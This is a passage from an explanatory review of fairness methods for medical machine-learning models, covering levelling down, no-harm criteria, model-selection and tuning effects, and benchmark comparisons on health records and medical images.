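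*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) explains why this is common. A model is least sure about patients near its cut-off, so reversing those decisions changes the gap a lot and overall accuracy only a little. Both groups have such patients, so a method that closes the gap by raising group B alone must also reverse decisions the model is surer about, which affects accuracy more. The paper cites a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that, for a well-calibrated model, the best strategy is to help one group and hurt the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran the tutorial code of two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and the gaps closed because the lower group rose and the higher group fell.

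### A stronger penalty on chest X-rays

At least one group gains in the example, but Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, found losses in every group. They used 376,206 images from MIMIC-CXR and 222,792 from CheXpert, and trained separate networks to recognise "no finding", fractures and pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). They compared performance by sex, by race and across four age bands.

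They kept a sixth of each dataset for testing and split the rest into five parts. For each setting they trained five networks, each with a different part held back for validation, and chose the setting with the best average AUC in the worst-served subgroup. They tested nine methods besides ERM. The two simple ones were balanced ERM, which is ERM with resampling, and a separate model for each subgroup. Four others aimed at equalised odds and three at better results in the worst-served subgroup. None of these seven outperformed balanced ERM.

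The equalised-odds methods hardly seemed to narrow the gaps in true and false positive rates because the selection rule had favoured settings with a weak penalty. Zhang and colleagues therefore increased the penalty's weight, λ, step by step up to 100 in three of these methods. One was adversarial training. Another, MeanMatch, penalises differences between subgroups in the average predicted risk of patients with the same diagnosis. The third, MMDMatch, compares the whole distribution of predicted risks instead of the average. With λ at zero, all three are the same as balanced ERM.

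The reported results of this sweep are for "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR, with race as the attribute. At high values of λ, all three methods eliminated the gaps between racial groups in recall (the true positive rate) and specificity (1 minus the false positive rate). But AUC dropped sharply and calibration worsened in every group. Recall sometimes rose, but specificity then fell correspondingly. Otherwise, no value of λ improved any measure for any group.

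A network can satisfy such a penalty without learning anything useful about the worse-served group. Suppose that sick patients have an average predicted risk of 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B. If training moves every prediction halfway towards 0.4, the averages become 0.6 and 0.5, and the gap halves. If every prediction becomes 0.4, the gap is zero, but the model is useless. Neither change requires the network to identify a patient's group.

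Some loss of calibration was unavoidable. When disease rates differ between groups, an imperfect model that is calibrated in each group cannot also match the groups on both the average predicted risk of sick patients and that of healthy patients. These rates differ in MIMIC-CXR, where "no finding" applies to 44% of the X-rays from Black patients and 35% of those from white patients.

The penalty may also have been the wrong remedy. The ERM network showed no significant difference between Black and white patients in AUC or calibration. The two groups differed in recall and specificity at a fixed cut-off, but this can happen just because disease rates differ, as Bernhardt and colleagues had argued. The penalty therefore worsened a ranking that was about equally good for both groups. Zhang and colleagues add that some gaps need no correction, for instance when older patients have several diseases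 and their X-rays are harder to read.

### Losses for every group in computer vision

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested seven existing fairness methods on CelebA, the celebrity photographs, and compared each with the same kind of network without a fairness method. The networks recognised features such as glasses and smiles, and the subgroups were men and women. The table shows some of the results, in per cent, averaged over 13 features. "Better" and "worse" refer to the subgroups with the higher and lower figures, respectively.

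| Method | Accuracy, better | Accuracy, worse | True positive rate, better | True positive rate, worse | True positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, one network per feature | 94.46 | 90.14 | 73.88 | 61.34 | 12.54 |
| Fairness penalty | 94.42 | 87.86 | 56.11 | 52.34 | 3.77 |
| Synthetic images | 94.59 | 90.35 | 73.43 | 58.32 | 15.11 |
| ERM, one network for all features | 93.66 | 89.52 | 72.29 | 57.09 | 15.20 |
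| Reweighting | 93.35 | 89.06 | 67.41 | 59.74 | 7.67 |
| Separate classifiers | 93.04 | 88.93 | 75.61 | 66.05 | 9.56 |

The penalty removed more than two thirds of the true positive gap, but the true positive rate fell by 18 points in one group and 9 in the other. The accuracy gap grew from 4.3 points to 6.6. Overall accuracy fell by just 1.4 points, so if a paper reported only that and the true positive gap, the model would seem much fairer and only slightly less accurate.

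All seven methods lowered accuracy in the worse-served group, but their effects on true positive rates varied. Reweighting raised the lower rate and reduced the higher one, while separate classifiers raised both. A hospital that cared more about missed cases than false alarms might prefer either method to ERM, so the finding that every group does worse depends partly on using accuracy as the measure.

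Zietlow and colleagues attribute the losses to fairness overfitting, since a large network makes almost no training errors that a fairness method could redistribute. The method can still make the network worse, for example by adding noise to training or stopping it early. If this hurts the better-served group more, the gap between groups shrinks. They recommend judging methods by accuracy in the worst-served group and advise against using the lowest true positive rate, because a model that flags everyone gets a perfect score.

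Their own method, g-SMOTE, reduces errors on new images by adding synthetic photographs, which a generator network makes by blending similar images with the same label. It slightly raised accuracy for both sexes but widened the true positive gap between them, so a benchmark that ranked methods by that gap would place it below ERM. However, a smaller gap doesn't always mean a loss for the worst-served group. Another version of g-SMOTE added images for whichever subgroup was doing worst, with four subgroups defined by sex and by whether the person had the feature. Averaged over 32 features, accuracy in the worst subgroup rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, the true positive gap fell from 22 points to 12, and overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

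### A transfer between groups in tabular data

Models that use tabular data, such as health records, may behave differently from those that use images. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on 44 tasks, built from five public datasets and four types of model, from logistic regression to a small neural network. Every experiment was repeated 20 times. Thirty-two of the tasks had one sensitive attribute, with a privileged group that received the favourable prediction more often than the unprivileged group. The table counts the significant changes among the 256 combinations of method and task for these tasks.

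| Measure | Privileged group: fell | Privileged group: rose | Unprivileged group: fell | Unprivileged group: rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 133 | 19 | 8 | 164 |
| True positive rate | 130 | 19 | 11 | 142 |
| False positive rate | 117 | 17 | 7 | 156 |

Reweighting, one bias mitigation method, lowered the privileged group's average true positive rate from 70.4% to 64.6% and raised the other group's from 60.5% to 66.1%. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off. They found the same pattern in the 12 tasks with two attributes, where the most privileged of four groups usually lost and the least privileged usually gained.

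They suggest that training error explains the difference from computer vision. Training error averaged 9% in the single-attribute tasks, so the methods had errors to redistribute, and their effects on new data matched their effects in training.

All three rates rose together in the unprivileged group and fell together in the privileged group, as they would if the methods had just given each group a different cut-off. The results therefore don't show that the models became better at telling cases apart in the unprivileged group. Chen and colleagues count a false positive as a possible benefit, which makes sense for a loan but not for a cancer test. Only one of the five datasets concerns health care, and its task is to predict how much care people will need, not to make a diagnosis.

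They also applied the strongest method, MirrorFair, to the unprivileged group alone, leaving the other group's predictions unchanged. Compared with applying MirrorFair to everyone, this gave the privileged group a higher true positive rate in 16 of the 32 tasks and kept the unprivileged group's rate the same in 31. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly in 28 tasks. Yet the gap in selection rates was larger in 16, so judging fairness by that gap would favour applying MirrorFair to everyone, even though this often gave the privileged group a lower true positive rate.

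### Whether equality can justify a loss

Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise fairness researchers for adopting strict egalitarianism by default, because their gap measures compare groups and ignore how well any group fares. Strict egalitarianism is the view that only equality matters in distributing a good. A standard objection is that if three people are in a lifeboat that will sink unless one goes overboard, this view favours letting all three drown. Few philosophers accept that conclusion, and most egalitarians also value welfare.

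This criticism applies more to the fairness measures than to the methods, which also try to preserve overall accuracy. But preserving overall accuracy doesn't guarantee that accuracy is preserved for any particular group, as the CelebA results show.

The case for group fairness is strongest when patients compete for a scarce resource. Suppose a hospital has 100 intensive-care beds for two groups with equal need, and a model assigns 60 beds to one group and 40 to the other. Moving ten beds makes the shares equal, and every bed the first group loses goes to the second. This is why Zong and colleagues favour group fairness for intensive-care beds. They favour max-min fairness for diagnosis because a correct result for one patient takes nothing from another, and needlessly worsening performance for any group conflicts with the medical duties to do good and avoid harm.

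The two uses overlap in practice. When a cancer model flags patients for scans and the clinic can scan only a fixed number of people, those patients compete for places. Max-min fairness ignores the gap between groups, so a change can count as progress even if the better-served group receives nearly all the benefit.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept gap measures as a warning that a model may be harming some groups. They also accept that levelling down can sometimes serve a larger aim. Benton County, Oregon, for example, suspended all marriage licences while the state decided whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer could hold back a model's performance for the best-served group until it worked acceptably for everyone. They think such reasons rarely apply to machine learning, where levelling down usually happens unnoticed.

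Their alternative is a minimum rate that every group must reach. In the cut-off example, if the minimum true positive rate were 70%, the method would raise group B's rate halfway to group A's, with 2 extra errors, and leave A's unchanged. A minimum of 80% would raise B's rate to A's level, with 22 extra errors. On US census data, they equalised the rates at which a model predicted high incomes for men and women by raising only the women's rate, though this reduced accuracy more than the standard approach did.

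Zhang and colleagues give a practical reason to start with max-min fairness. A developer can always make a max-min fair model perform equally across groups by worsening its predictions for the better-served ones, but making an equal model max-min fair is much harder.

### The no-harm condition

Fairness without harm rules out levelling down by using ERM as a floor. Tan and colleagues, in NH-Fair, require that:

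R(h, s) ≤ R(h(ERM), s) for every subgroup s

Here R(h, s) is the expected error of model *h* on patients in subgroup *s*. ERM always meets this condition, so the condition has to be paired with a fairness goal, such as a smaller gap. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) combines the two. An earlier paper on health care, *Fairness With Minimal Harm* (2019), set the weaker aim of avoiding unnecessary harm, which allows harm to one group if another group cannot gain without it.

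Whether a model passes depends on how R weights different errors. In the example, raising group B halfway finds 10 more sick patients but causes 12 more false alarms. The model fails if both errors count equally, because group B is then worse off, but it passes if a missed case counts twice as much as a false alarm. The synthetic images on CelebA pass if R is based on accuracy but fail in both groups if it is based on the true positive rate.

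A model can also fail the condition by chance. Two ERM networks trained with different random seeds would often fail it when compared with each other, because one will usually be slightly worse in at least one subgroup. A benchmark therefore needs a threshold for how large a loss counts as harm.

The condition also protects whatever advantage ERM gives the better-served group. Suppose a method raised accuracy from 60% to 80% in one subgroup and lowered it from 90.0% to 89.9% in the other. It would fail the no-harm condition despite being a clear improvement under both group fairness and max-min fairness.

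## How tuning and model selection change the result

A method such as GroupDRO is a training procedure, and each run can produce a different model. The developer has to choose the learning rate (the size of each update to the model's weights), the strength of any penalty and other settings. The random seed and the point at which training stops also affect the result. With 20 combinations of settings, three seeds and a saved copy after each of 30 passes through the data, one method yields 1,800 models. A benchmark usually reports one model per seed, chosen by applying a selection rule to validation data from patients held back from both training and testing.

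Researchers don't agree on the rule for selecting a model. Zong and colleagues listed the rules in 17 papers on fairness methods and benchmarks. Five papers stated no rule. In three, the rule was to pick the model with the best result in the worst-served subgroup, and several used overall error or overall AUC. A 2021 benchmark by Reddy and colleagues reported the best test result for each metric separately, so the accuracy and fairness reported for a method could come from two different models.

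### Four selection rules

Suppose a method has produced four models, and a majority group makes up 80% of the patients. The last column is explained below.

| Model | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Overall accuracy | Gap | Distance to ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.780 | 0.876 | 0.120 | 0.050 |
| B | 0.870 | 0.830 | 0.862 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| C | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.000 | 0.104 |
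| D | 0.885 | 0.825 | 0.873 | 0.060 | 0.016 |

Selecting for the best overall performance gives A. This rule weights each group by its size, so the choice depends on the mix of patients. A beats D only when the majority group makes up more than 75% of patients.

Minimax selection first discards every model that is not on the Pareto front. This removes C, because B and D are better for both groups. Of the remaining models, it selects B, which has the highest accuracy in its worst-served group. The first step matters when models tie. A model with 0.83 in both groups would have the same minimum as B, but it would be discarded because B is better for the majority.

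Distance to optimal (DTO) starts from an ideal point that combines the best accuracy any model achieved in each group, here 0.900 and 0.830. It then picks the model nearest to that point:

distance of D = √[(0.900 − 0.885)² + (0.830 − 0.825)²] = 0.016

D is selected because its accuracy is close to the best in both groups. The ideal point depends on which other models are in the set. Adding a fifth model with accuracies of 0.98 and 0.60 would move the point to 0.98 and 0.83. The fifth model would be far from that point, but A would be slightly nearer to it than D (0.094 against 0.095).

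The smallest-gap rule favours levelling down, because it selects C even though B is 7 points better for the majority and 3 points better for the minority.

A paper that uses different selection rules for different methods can therefore report an improvement where there is none. Suppose that ERM and a new fairness method both produce these four models. If the paper selects ERM's model by overall accuracy and the new method's by minimax, it will compare A with B. The new method will seem to raise the minority's accuracy by 5 points and cut the gap by two thirds.

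### What the rule does to real results

Zong and colleagues measured the effect of the rule on ERM alone, with no bias mitigation. They trained ERM with many settings on all 18 pairings of dataset and attribute in MEDFAIR, then applied three of the rules, with AUC in place of accuracy, to the same models. They ranked the rules from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) for each pairing. The table gives the average ranks on test data.

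| Selection rule | Overall AUC | Worst-group AUC | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall AUC | 1.56 | 2.53 | 2.29 |
| DTO | 2.19 | 1.93 | 2.05 |
| Minimax on the Pareto front | 2.29 | 1.49 | 1.65 |

Minimax selection gave significantly better worst-group AUC than selection by overall AUC. It did worse on overall AUC, but not significantly. The average ranks differed by 0.73, just under the difference of about 0.78 needed for significance with three rules and 18 comparisons. A hospital can thus improve max-min fairness without any special training method, probably with a small loss in overall AUC.

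Average ranks don't show how large the improvement is. In the raw results, minimax selection raised worst-group AUC by about 0.01 on average and lowered overall AUC by about half as much. On the two large chest X-ray collections, none of the gains reached 0.006. The big changes, both up and down, were on small datasets. On the 308 lung scans, AUC in the worst-served age group rose from 0.570 to 0.650, while on the 384 retina scans it fell from 0.983 to 0.914. Both validation sets contain only 30 to 40 scans, so chance strongly affects which model is selected. The raw results also contain at least one error. For brain scans compared by sex, the worst-group AUC is given as 0.785 and the gap as 0.249, which would make the other sex's AUC 1.034, above the maximum of 1.

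Early stopping may also have made the selection rules look more alike than they are. Training always stopped once worst-group AUC on the validation set had failed to improve for five passes, whichever selection rule was used afterwards. Even when models were selected by overall AUC, the candidates had therefore already stopped training at a good point for the worst-served group.

The rule can also determine whether a method seems to have any effect. The equalised-odds methods that Zhang and colleagues tested at first seemed to do nothing, because selection by worst-group AUC had rejected every strongly penalised model. Invented figures show how this works:

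| Penalty weight λ | Worst-group AUC | Gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 12 points |
| 1 | 0.83 | 8 points |
| 100 | 0.74 | 1 point |

Selecting for the highest worst-group AUC picks the first model, which hardly differs from one trained without a penalty. Selecting for the smallest gap picks the third. From the same three models, one study would conclude that the penalty does nothing, missing how far it can reduce the gap, while another would conclude that it nearly removes the gap. If the second study reported only the gap, it would miss the loss of AUC.

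### How much tuning each method gets

A selection rule can only choose among the models that tuning produced. In the tuning study for NH-Fair, published in February 2026, Tan and colleagues trained ERM on seven image datasets, varying one choice at a time. They found that the optimiser, its learning rate and the starting weights deserve the most attention.

An optimiser turns training errors into changes in the weights. SGD, the simplest, uses the same learning rate for every weight, while Adam, AdamW and Adagrad adapt the step size to each weight. The table shows ERM's results on the two medical datasets, averaged over five runs. NH-Fair compares patients under 60 with those over 60 in HAM10000, and lighter skin with darker skin in Fitzpatrick17k.

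| Optimiser | HAM10000, worst-group AUC | HAM10000, gap | Fitzpatrick17k, worst-group AUC | Fitzpatrick17k, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.847 | 0.041 | 0.884 | 0.029 |
| Adam | 0.817 | 0.045 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| AdamW | 0.844 | 0.034 | 0.905 | 0.021 |
| Adagrad | 0.820 | 0.053 | 0.904 | 0.035 |

No optimiser is best on every dataset. SGD gave the highest worst-group AUC on HAM10000 but one of the lowest on Fitzpatrick17k. Some of the difference on HAM10000 may be chance, because repeated runs with the same optimiser typically varied by 0.01 to 0.03.

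Even so, differences of this size can change the outcome of a comparison. In NH-Fair's main comparison, every method can use either SGD or Adam, and the selected ERM model on HAM10000 uses SGD. Three of the 13 mitigation methods have a higher worst-group AUC than that model. If the benchmark had trained ERM only with Adam and changed nothing else, 11 of the 13 would have beaten it. On Fitzpatrick17k, ERM with AdamW has a worst-group AUC as high as that of any of the 13 methods. AdamW might have improved those methods too, so this result doesn't prove that they are useless.

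Networks pretrained on everyday photographs usually performed better overall than networks trained from scratch, especially on small datasets such as Fitzpatrick17k. Performance also improved for the worst-served groups, but the gaps between groups did not reliably shrink.

Tan and colleagues calculated how much the average results varied across four optimisers, six batch sizes (the number of images per training step) and four network depths. The optimiser caused the most variation in 23 of the 35 cases, which covered five measures on each of seven datasets. Greater depth did not consistently make models fairer, and the usual penalty on large weights changed most fairness results by less than half a point.

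Their advice to give batch size a low priority applies less well to medical images. On Fitzpatrick17k, worst-group AUC fell from 0.895 with batches of 32 to 0.855 with batches of 1,024, a larger difference than changing the optimiser made. Zong and colleagues used SGD for every method and batches of 1,024 for all two-dimensional images, including the Fitzpatrick17k photographs.

Tuning can also be unequal when every method gets the same number of attempts. In MEDFAIR, ERM has one setting to tune, the learning rate, while the disentanglement method ODR has five, so the same 20 search runs cover far less of ODR's possible range. The learning-rate ranges also differed. The best value for nearly all methods was around 0.0001, which is in the middle of the range searched for ERM (0.00001 to 0.001) but at the lower end of the range for most other methods. Both differences favour ERM, and the benchmark's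 main finding is that no method significantly outperforms it. NH-Fair allowed more tuning, with 100 to 200 searches for each method and dataset, depending on the method's complexity.

Some new papers fix these settings for all methods. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty that works on several attributes at once. In each batch, the penalty finds the subgroup whose sick patients have the lowest average predicted risk and the subgroup whose healthy patients have the highest. Training then pushes those patients' scores away from the scores of patients with the opposite diagnosis.

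The researchers compared their penalty with ordinary training and five other methods on chest X-rays and on 3,300 maps of the retina's nerve layer. They trained every model for 30 passes through the data, with batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.001. They tuned the penalty's weight on validation data for a good balance of equalised odds and AUC, the same measures they report, but they describe no tuning of the other methods.

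On the retina maps, Kurian and colleagues' method had an equalised-odds disparity (0 means equal error rates) of 0.226, compared with 0.354 for ordinary training and 0.252 for FaMI, the best competing method. Its AUC was 0.006 below that of ordinary training, while FaMI's was 0.061 below. FaMI's larger loss could come from the method itself, or from a shared learning rate or FaMI settings that did not suit these data. Kurian and colleagues repeated every experiment with six seeds, which measures chance variation but cannot show which explanation is correct.

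### From validation data to test data

For NH-Fair, Tan and colleagues designed a selection rule around the no-harm condition. They first choose an ERM model by DTO, then sort each mitigation method's models into four zones by how each group fares compared with that ERM model. The table's examples use model D from above, with accuracies of 0.885 and 0.825, as the ERM baseline.

| Zone | Better-served group | Worse-served group | Example | Model chosen within the zone |
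|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Gains | Gains | 0.890, 0.840 | Smallest gap |
| Sub-optimal | Loses | Gains | 0.860, 0.840 | Smallest gap |
| Degradation | Loses | Loses | 0.870, 0.820 | Nearest to ERM |
| Unwanted | Gains | Loses | 0.900, 0.800 | None |

The rule selects a model from the optimal zone if there is one, otherwise from the sub-optimal zone, and from the degradation zone only if both are empty. Choosing the smallest gap is safer here than in the earlier example because every model in the optimal zone is better than ERM for both groups.

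These steps all use validation data, so Tan and colleagues checked which zone each chosen model fell into on test data. The table shows the number of datasets, out of seven, on which each method's model was in the optimal zone.

| Method | What it does | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | Randomly rotates, shifts or otherwise alters training images | 7 | 7 |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on balanced data | 7 | 2 |
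| FSCL | Gives images with the same label similar representations across groups | 6 | 4 |
| Mixup | Blends images from different groups | 4 | 3 |
| MCDP | Adds a fairness penalty | 4 | 2 |
| Resampling | Balances the groups | 3 | 2 |
| GroupDRO | Minimises the largest subgroup error | 2 | 1 |
| FIS | Adds the training images that most help on validation data | 2 | 0 |

Both times, RandAugment was better than ERM for both groups on all seven datasets. For the other seven methods in the table, the total fell from 28 to 14. Across the 12 methods that ran on every dataset, the chosen model was in the same zone on validation and test data in only 46 of 84 cases.

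A drop is expected when a rule searches a hundred or more models for one that beats a fixed target, because some will beat it by luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to new patients. FIS also uses the validation set twice, because it picks training images by their estimated effect on that set. DFR may do the same. It usually retrains the last layer on held-out data, and if that data came from the validation set, results on that set would make the method look better than it is.

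The optimal zone also has a weakness as a definition of fairness, because it doesn't require a smaller gap than ERM's. RandAugment was at least as good as ERM on all seven datasets by max-min fairness, but it was worse on five of them by group fairness, because its average gap on the test data was wider. On HAM10000, for example, the average gap was 0.041 with ERM and 0.050 with RandAugment, while average worst-group AUC was the same.

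GroupDRO's results on HAM10000 show how the rule can reverse a comparison. These are averages on the test data:

| Training | Selection rule | Overall AUC | Worst-group AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Best overall AUC | 0.883 | 0.836 | 0.053 |
| GroupDRO | Best overall AUC | 0.890 | 0.852 | 0.043 |
| ERM | DTO | 0.884 | 0.847 | 0.041 |
| GroupDRO | Four zones | 0.877 | 0.840 | 0.050 |

GroupDRO is better than ERM on all three measures when both models are selected by overall AUC, but worse on all three under NH-Fair's own selection rules. The four-zone rule is supposed to find a fairer model. The GroupDRO models it chose scored better on equalised odds than those selected by overall AUC (0.909 against 0.861, where 1 means equal error rates), but worse on these three measures. The validation set has about 1,000 images, of which roughly 140 show malignant lesions, so small differences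 between models are hard to measure reliably. Averaging over several validation sets, as Zhang and colleagues did with five, makes it less likely that a model is chosen by luck.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

A benchmark can compare methods by their curves instead of selecting one model from each. It plots all of a method's models by performance and fairness, then joins those that no other model from the same method beats on both measures. This curve is also a Pareto front, but its axes are performance and fairness instead of the results for two groups.

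Hypervolume reduces such a curve to one number, which is an area when there are two measures. Suppose one axis is balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on sick patients and accuracy on healthy patients) and the other is the equalised-odds gap. The reference point is a useless and unfair model with a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and a gap of 1. A model with a balanced accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.10 covers an area of 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225. Adding a second model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.30, extends the area by 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035, to a total of 0.260. A perfect model would cover 0.5.

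Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues used this measure in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (November 2026) to test a term added to fairness penalties. Ordinary penalties compare the scores a model gives to different groups, but equal average scores can hide differences in how the model arrives at them. For example, one feature might raise women's scores by 0.3 relative to men's while another lowers them by 0.3. The added term therefore penalizes differences between groups in each feature's contribution to the score.

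The study trained 960 models on HAM10000, with sex as the attribute, and on Harvard-GF, a glaucoma dataset, with race as the attribute. The table shows the hypervolume for three existing penalties, with and without the addition.

| Penalty | HAM10000, alone | HAM10000, with addition | Harvard-GF, alone | Harvard-GF, with addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanEodd | 0.2450 | 0.2622 | 0.2474 | 0.2577 |
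| Fairret | 0.2502 | 0.2540 | 0.2496 | 0.2552 |
| DiffEodd | 0.2335 | 0.2581 | 0.2528 | 0.2593 |

ERM scored 0.2254 on HAM10000 and 0.2394 on Harvard-GF, lower than every penalty. The addition raised the hypervolume by 1.5% to 10.6% across all six comparisons, and every 95% confidence interval for the gain was above zero.

The comparison requires no selection rule, but the methods were tuned unequally. ERM had one setting, each penalty alone had five, and each penalty with the addition had 25, because Özbulak and colleagues tried every combination of two weights. Adding a model to a set can enlarge the hypervolume but never reduce it, so the larger sets had an advantage. The researchers also drew the curves from test results, so models that scored well by chance help form them. Their intervals account for chance in the sample of patients but not for the unequal number of settings. Comparing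 each penalty alone with random sets of five from the 25 settings with the addition would show how much of the gain comes from the extra attempts.

A curve shows what a method could achieve if someone knew in advance which model to choose. But the hospital has to choose using validation data, and the NH-Fair check suggests that the chosen model will often do worse than the curve shows.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared curves in a way that also accounts for differences between the underlying models. They asked whether fairness training achieves anything that adjusting each group's decision threshold cannot. They argue that earlier comparisons with threshold adjustment made two mistakes. First, the methods started from models of different quality, so a method could perform better just because its underlying risk scores were better. Second,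 researchers usually adjusted thresholds until error rates were exactly equal, while the competing methods kept more accuracy by leaving a gap.

Their adjustment allows a chosen amount of inequality. It looks for the thresholds that give the highest accuracy while satisfying:

largest difference between any two groups in true positive rate or false positive rate ≤ r

Setting r = 0 requires equal error rates, while removing the limit on r means choosing the thresholds for accuracy alone. Cruz and Hardt call the unlimited case unprocessing, because it removes the effect of a fairness constraint on a model's decisions and shows how good the model's risk scores are.

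Suppose an ordinary model has an accuracy of 0.82 and a gap of 0.20, while one trained with a fairness method has an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.05. Neither is better on both measures. With thresholds set for accuracy alone, the fair model reaches 0.81, still below 0.82, so its risk scores are probably weaker. The next step is to adjust the ordinary model's thresholds until its gap is also 0.05. If its accuracy is then 0.805, the fairness training gave no benefit over adjusting thresholds.

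Cruz and Hardt did this with US census data, on tasks such as predicting income or health insurance coverage, mainly comparing four racial groups. On each dataset they trained 1,000 models, using 50 random combinations of settings for each of 20 algorithms. They unprocessed all of them on validation data and kept the most accurate one, ignoring fairness. They then adjusted its thresholds for a range of values of r and measured the results on test data.

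The curve from that one model matched or beat all 1,000 models, whichever algorithm had produced them. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models across all their experiments, which also included a survey of medical spending. Some fairness methods had higher test accuracy than ordinary training. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing may be one reason, since one of these methods took about ten times as long to train. If a fairness method produces the best risk scores, their procedure adjusts the thresholds of that method's model.

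Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data, where standard methods probably produce risk scores close to the best possible. When scores are that good, adjusting thresholds is in theory a near-optimal way to equalise error rates. Scores for medical images may not be that good. Most of Cruz and Hardt's datasets also had between 600,000 and 2.3 million rows, enough to set a reliable threshold for each group, whereas many medical datasets have a few hundred scans.

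Their result also applies only to error rates. Moving a threshold does not change how a model ranks patients within a group, so it cannot raise the worst-group AUC, which is the measure of max-min fairness in MEDFAIR. For image models, threshold adjustment is a strong baseline when the aim is equal error rates, but improving the ranking in a poorly served group requires a better model.

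## What comparisons on medical data have found

Since 2021, researchers have run five large comparisons on medical data to see whether any bias mitigation method produces a better model for poorly served subgroups. Most found no method that reliably does better than ordinary training or simple balancing. The two methods with the best average ranks, SWAD and random image augmentation, use no information about subgroups. Developers have reported clear gains from several 2026 methods, but they measured success differently.

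### Health records

In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested methods meant to help the worst-served subgroup. They used the records of 212,140 patients in STARR, a Stanford hospital database, to predict at admission whether a patient would die in hospital, stay for at least seven days or return within 30 days. They also predicted deaths in two intensive-care databases, MIMIC-III (21,139 patients) and eICU (30,680). They compared subgroups by sex, by age band, and by race or ethnicity.

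The baseline was empirical risk minimization (ERM) on all patients. The alternatives were training a separate model for each subgroup, using training batches with equal numbers from each subgroup, selecting models by their performance on the worst-served subgroup, and applying five versions of GroupDRO-style worst-group training.

The different versions of worst-group training were needed because the subgroup with the largest error is not always the one the model serves worst. In STARR, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. If a model predicted the average risk for each patient's age band, its average error (cross-entropy) would be 0.04 in the younger band and 0.17 in the older one. Plain worst-group training would therefore concentrate on the older patients because more of them die. One version subtracts this baseline from each subgroup's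 error. Another compares subgroups by AUC, and two adjust for subgroup size.

The ERM model for predicting deaths in STARR had an AUC of 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men. Across age bands, its AUC ranged from 0.73 for the youngest and oldest patients to 0.89 for those aged 30 to 44. Yet none of the alternatives clearly raised the AUC of the worst-served subgroup. With age bands as the subgroups, worst-group training lowered AUC and worsened calibration, especially for younger patients. The version that subtracts the baseline error harmed performance the least and the AUC version harmed it the most, so unequal death rates explain only part of the failure.

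The few gains were small and mostly in calibration. Balanced batches cut the calibration error for Black patients from 0.0065 to about 0.003. Selecting models by worst-group AUC raised overall AUC by 0.007 but did not help the worst-served subgroup, unlike a similar rule that Zong and colleagues later tried on images. For readmission, no method beat ERM. In the intensive-care databases, ERM performed best overall and for every subgroup.

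Pfohl and colleagues conclude that when ERM does not serve a subgroup well enough, developers may need to collect more data or data that make the outcome easier to predict. STARR contains only about 160 deaths among Black patients and 170 among patients under 30, and reweighting these cases adds no information about them. More cases would help a model learn which features matter. Better measurements would also help, because no training method can tell two patients apart if the record lacks the test result that separates them.

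### Medical images

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues compared methods on chest X-rays in what they believed was the first benchmark of bias mitigation in medical imaging. They set a higher standard by comparing each method with balanced ERM, which samples small subgroups more often, rather than only with ERM, and by calculating a 95% confidence interval for each difference. Balancing had done little to improve results on the health records, but on the X-rays it sometimes gave a higher AUC than either ERM or separate models, and no method outperformed balanced ERM on any measure.

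Two methods that need no subgroup labels performed worst. JTT ("just train twice") trains a network with ERM, then trains a second network with extra weight on the images that the first one misclassified. ARL trains an adversary to find images with large errors and give them more weight. Both produced less accurate and more poorly calibrated models. One possible reason is that software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so some apparent mistakes are wrong labels that both methods push the network to reproduce. Every method's AUC also remained much lower for older patients than for younger ones.

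Zong and colleagues extended the comparison to the ten datasets in MEDFAIR and ranked the methods on each pairing of dataset and attribute. They found some significant differences between mitigation methods, but no method ranked significantly above ERM on overall AUC, worst-group AUC or the AUC gap, whether the test patients came from the same source as the training data or a different one.

SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps, ranked first for overall AUC and worst-group AUC in both settings. Its lead over ERM was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, or the test may have been too weak to confirm it. SWAD tends to improve performance for all subgroups, but sometimes unequally, which can widen the gap between them. A clinic that judges models by how well they perform for the worst-off group (max-min fairness) therefore has more reason to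 use SWAD than one that wants equal performance across groups.

Zong and colleagues suggest that most methods fail because each targets a single cause of bias, while real datasets combine several. Resampling helps when a subgroup is small, and disentanglement helps when the network relies on a misleading clue, but neither corrects wrong labels. SWAD, by contrast, makes no assumption about the cause. The explanation is plausible, but MEDFAIR cannot confirm it because the benchmark does not separate the causes within each dataset.

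Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report a more favourable result for chest X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training data.

### Pretrained networks

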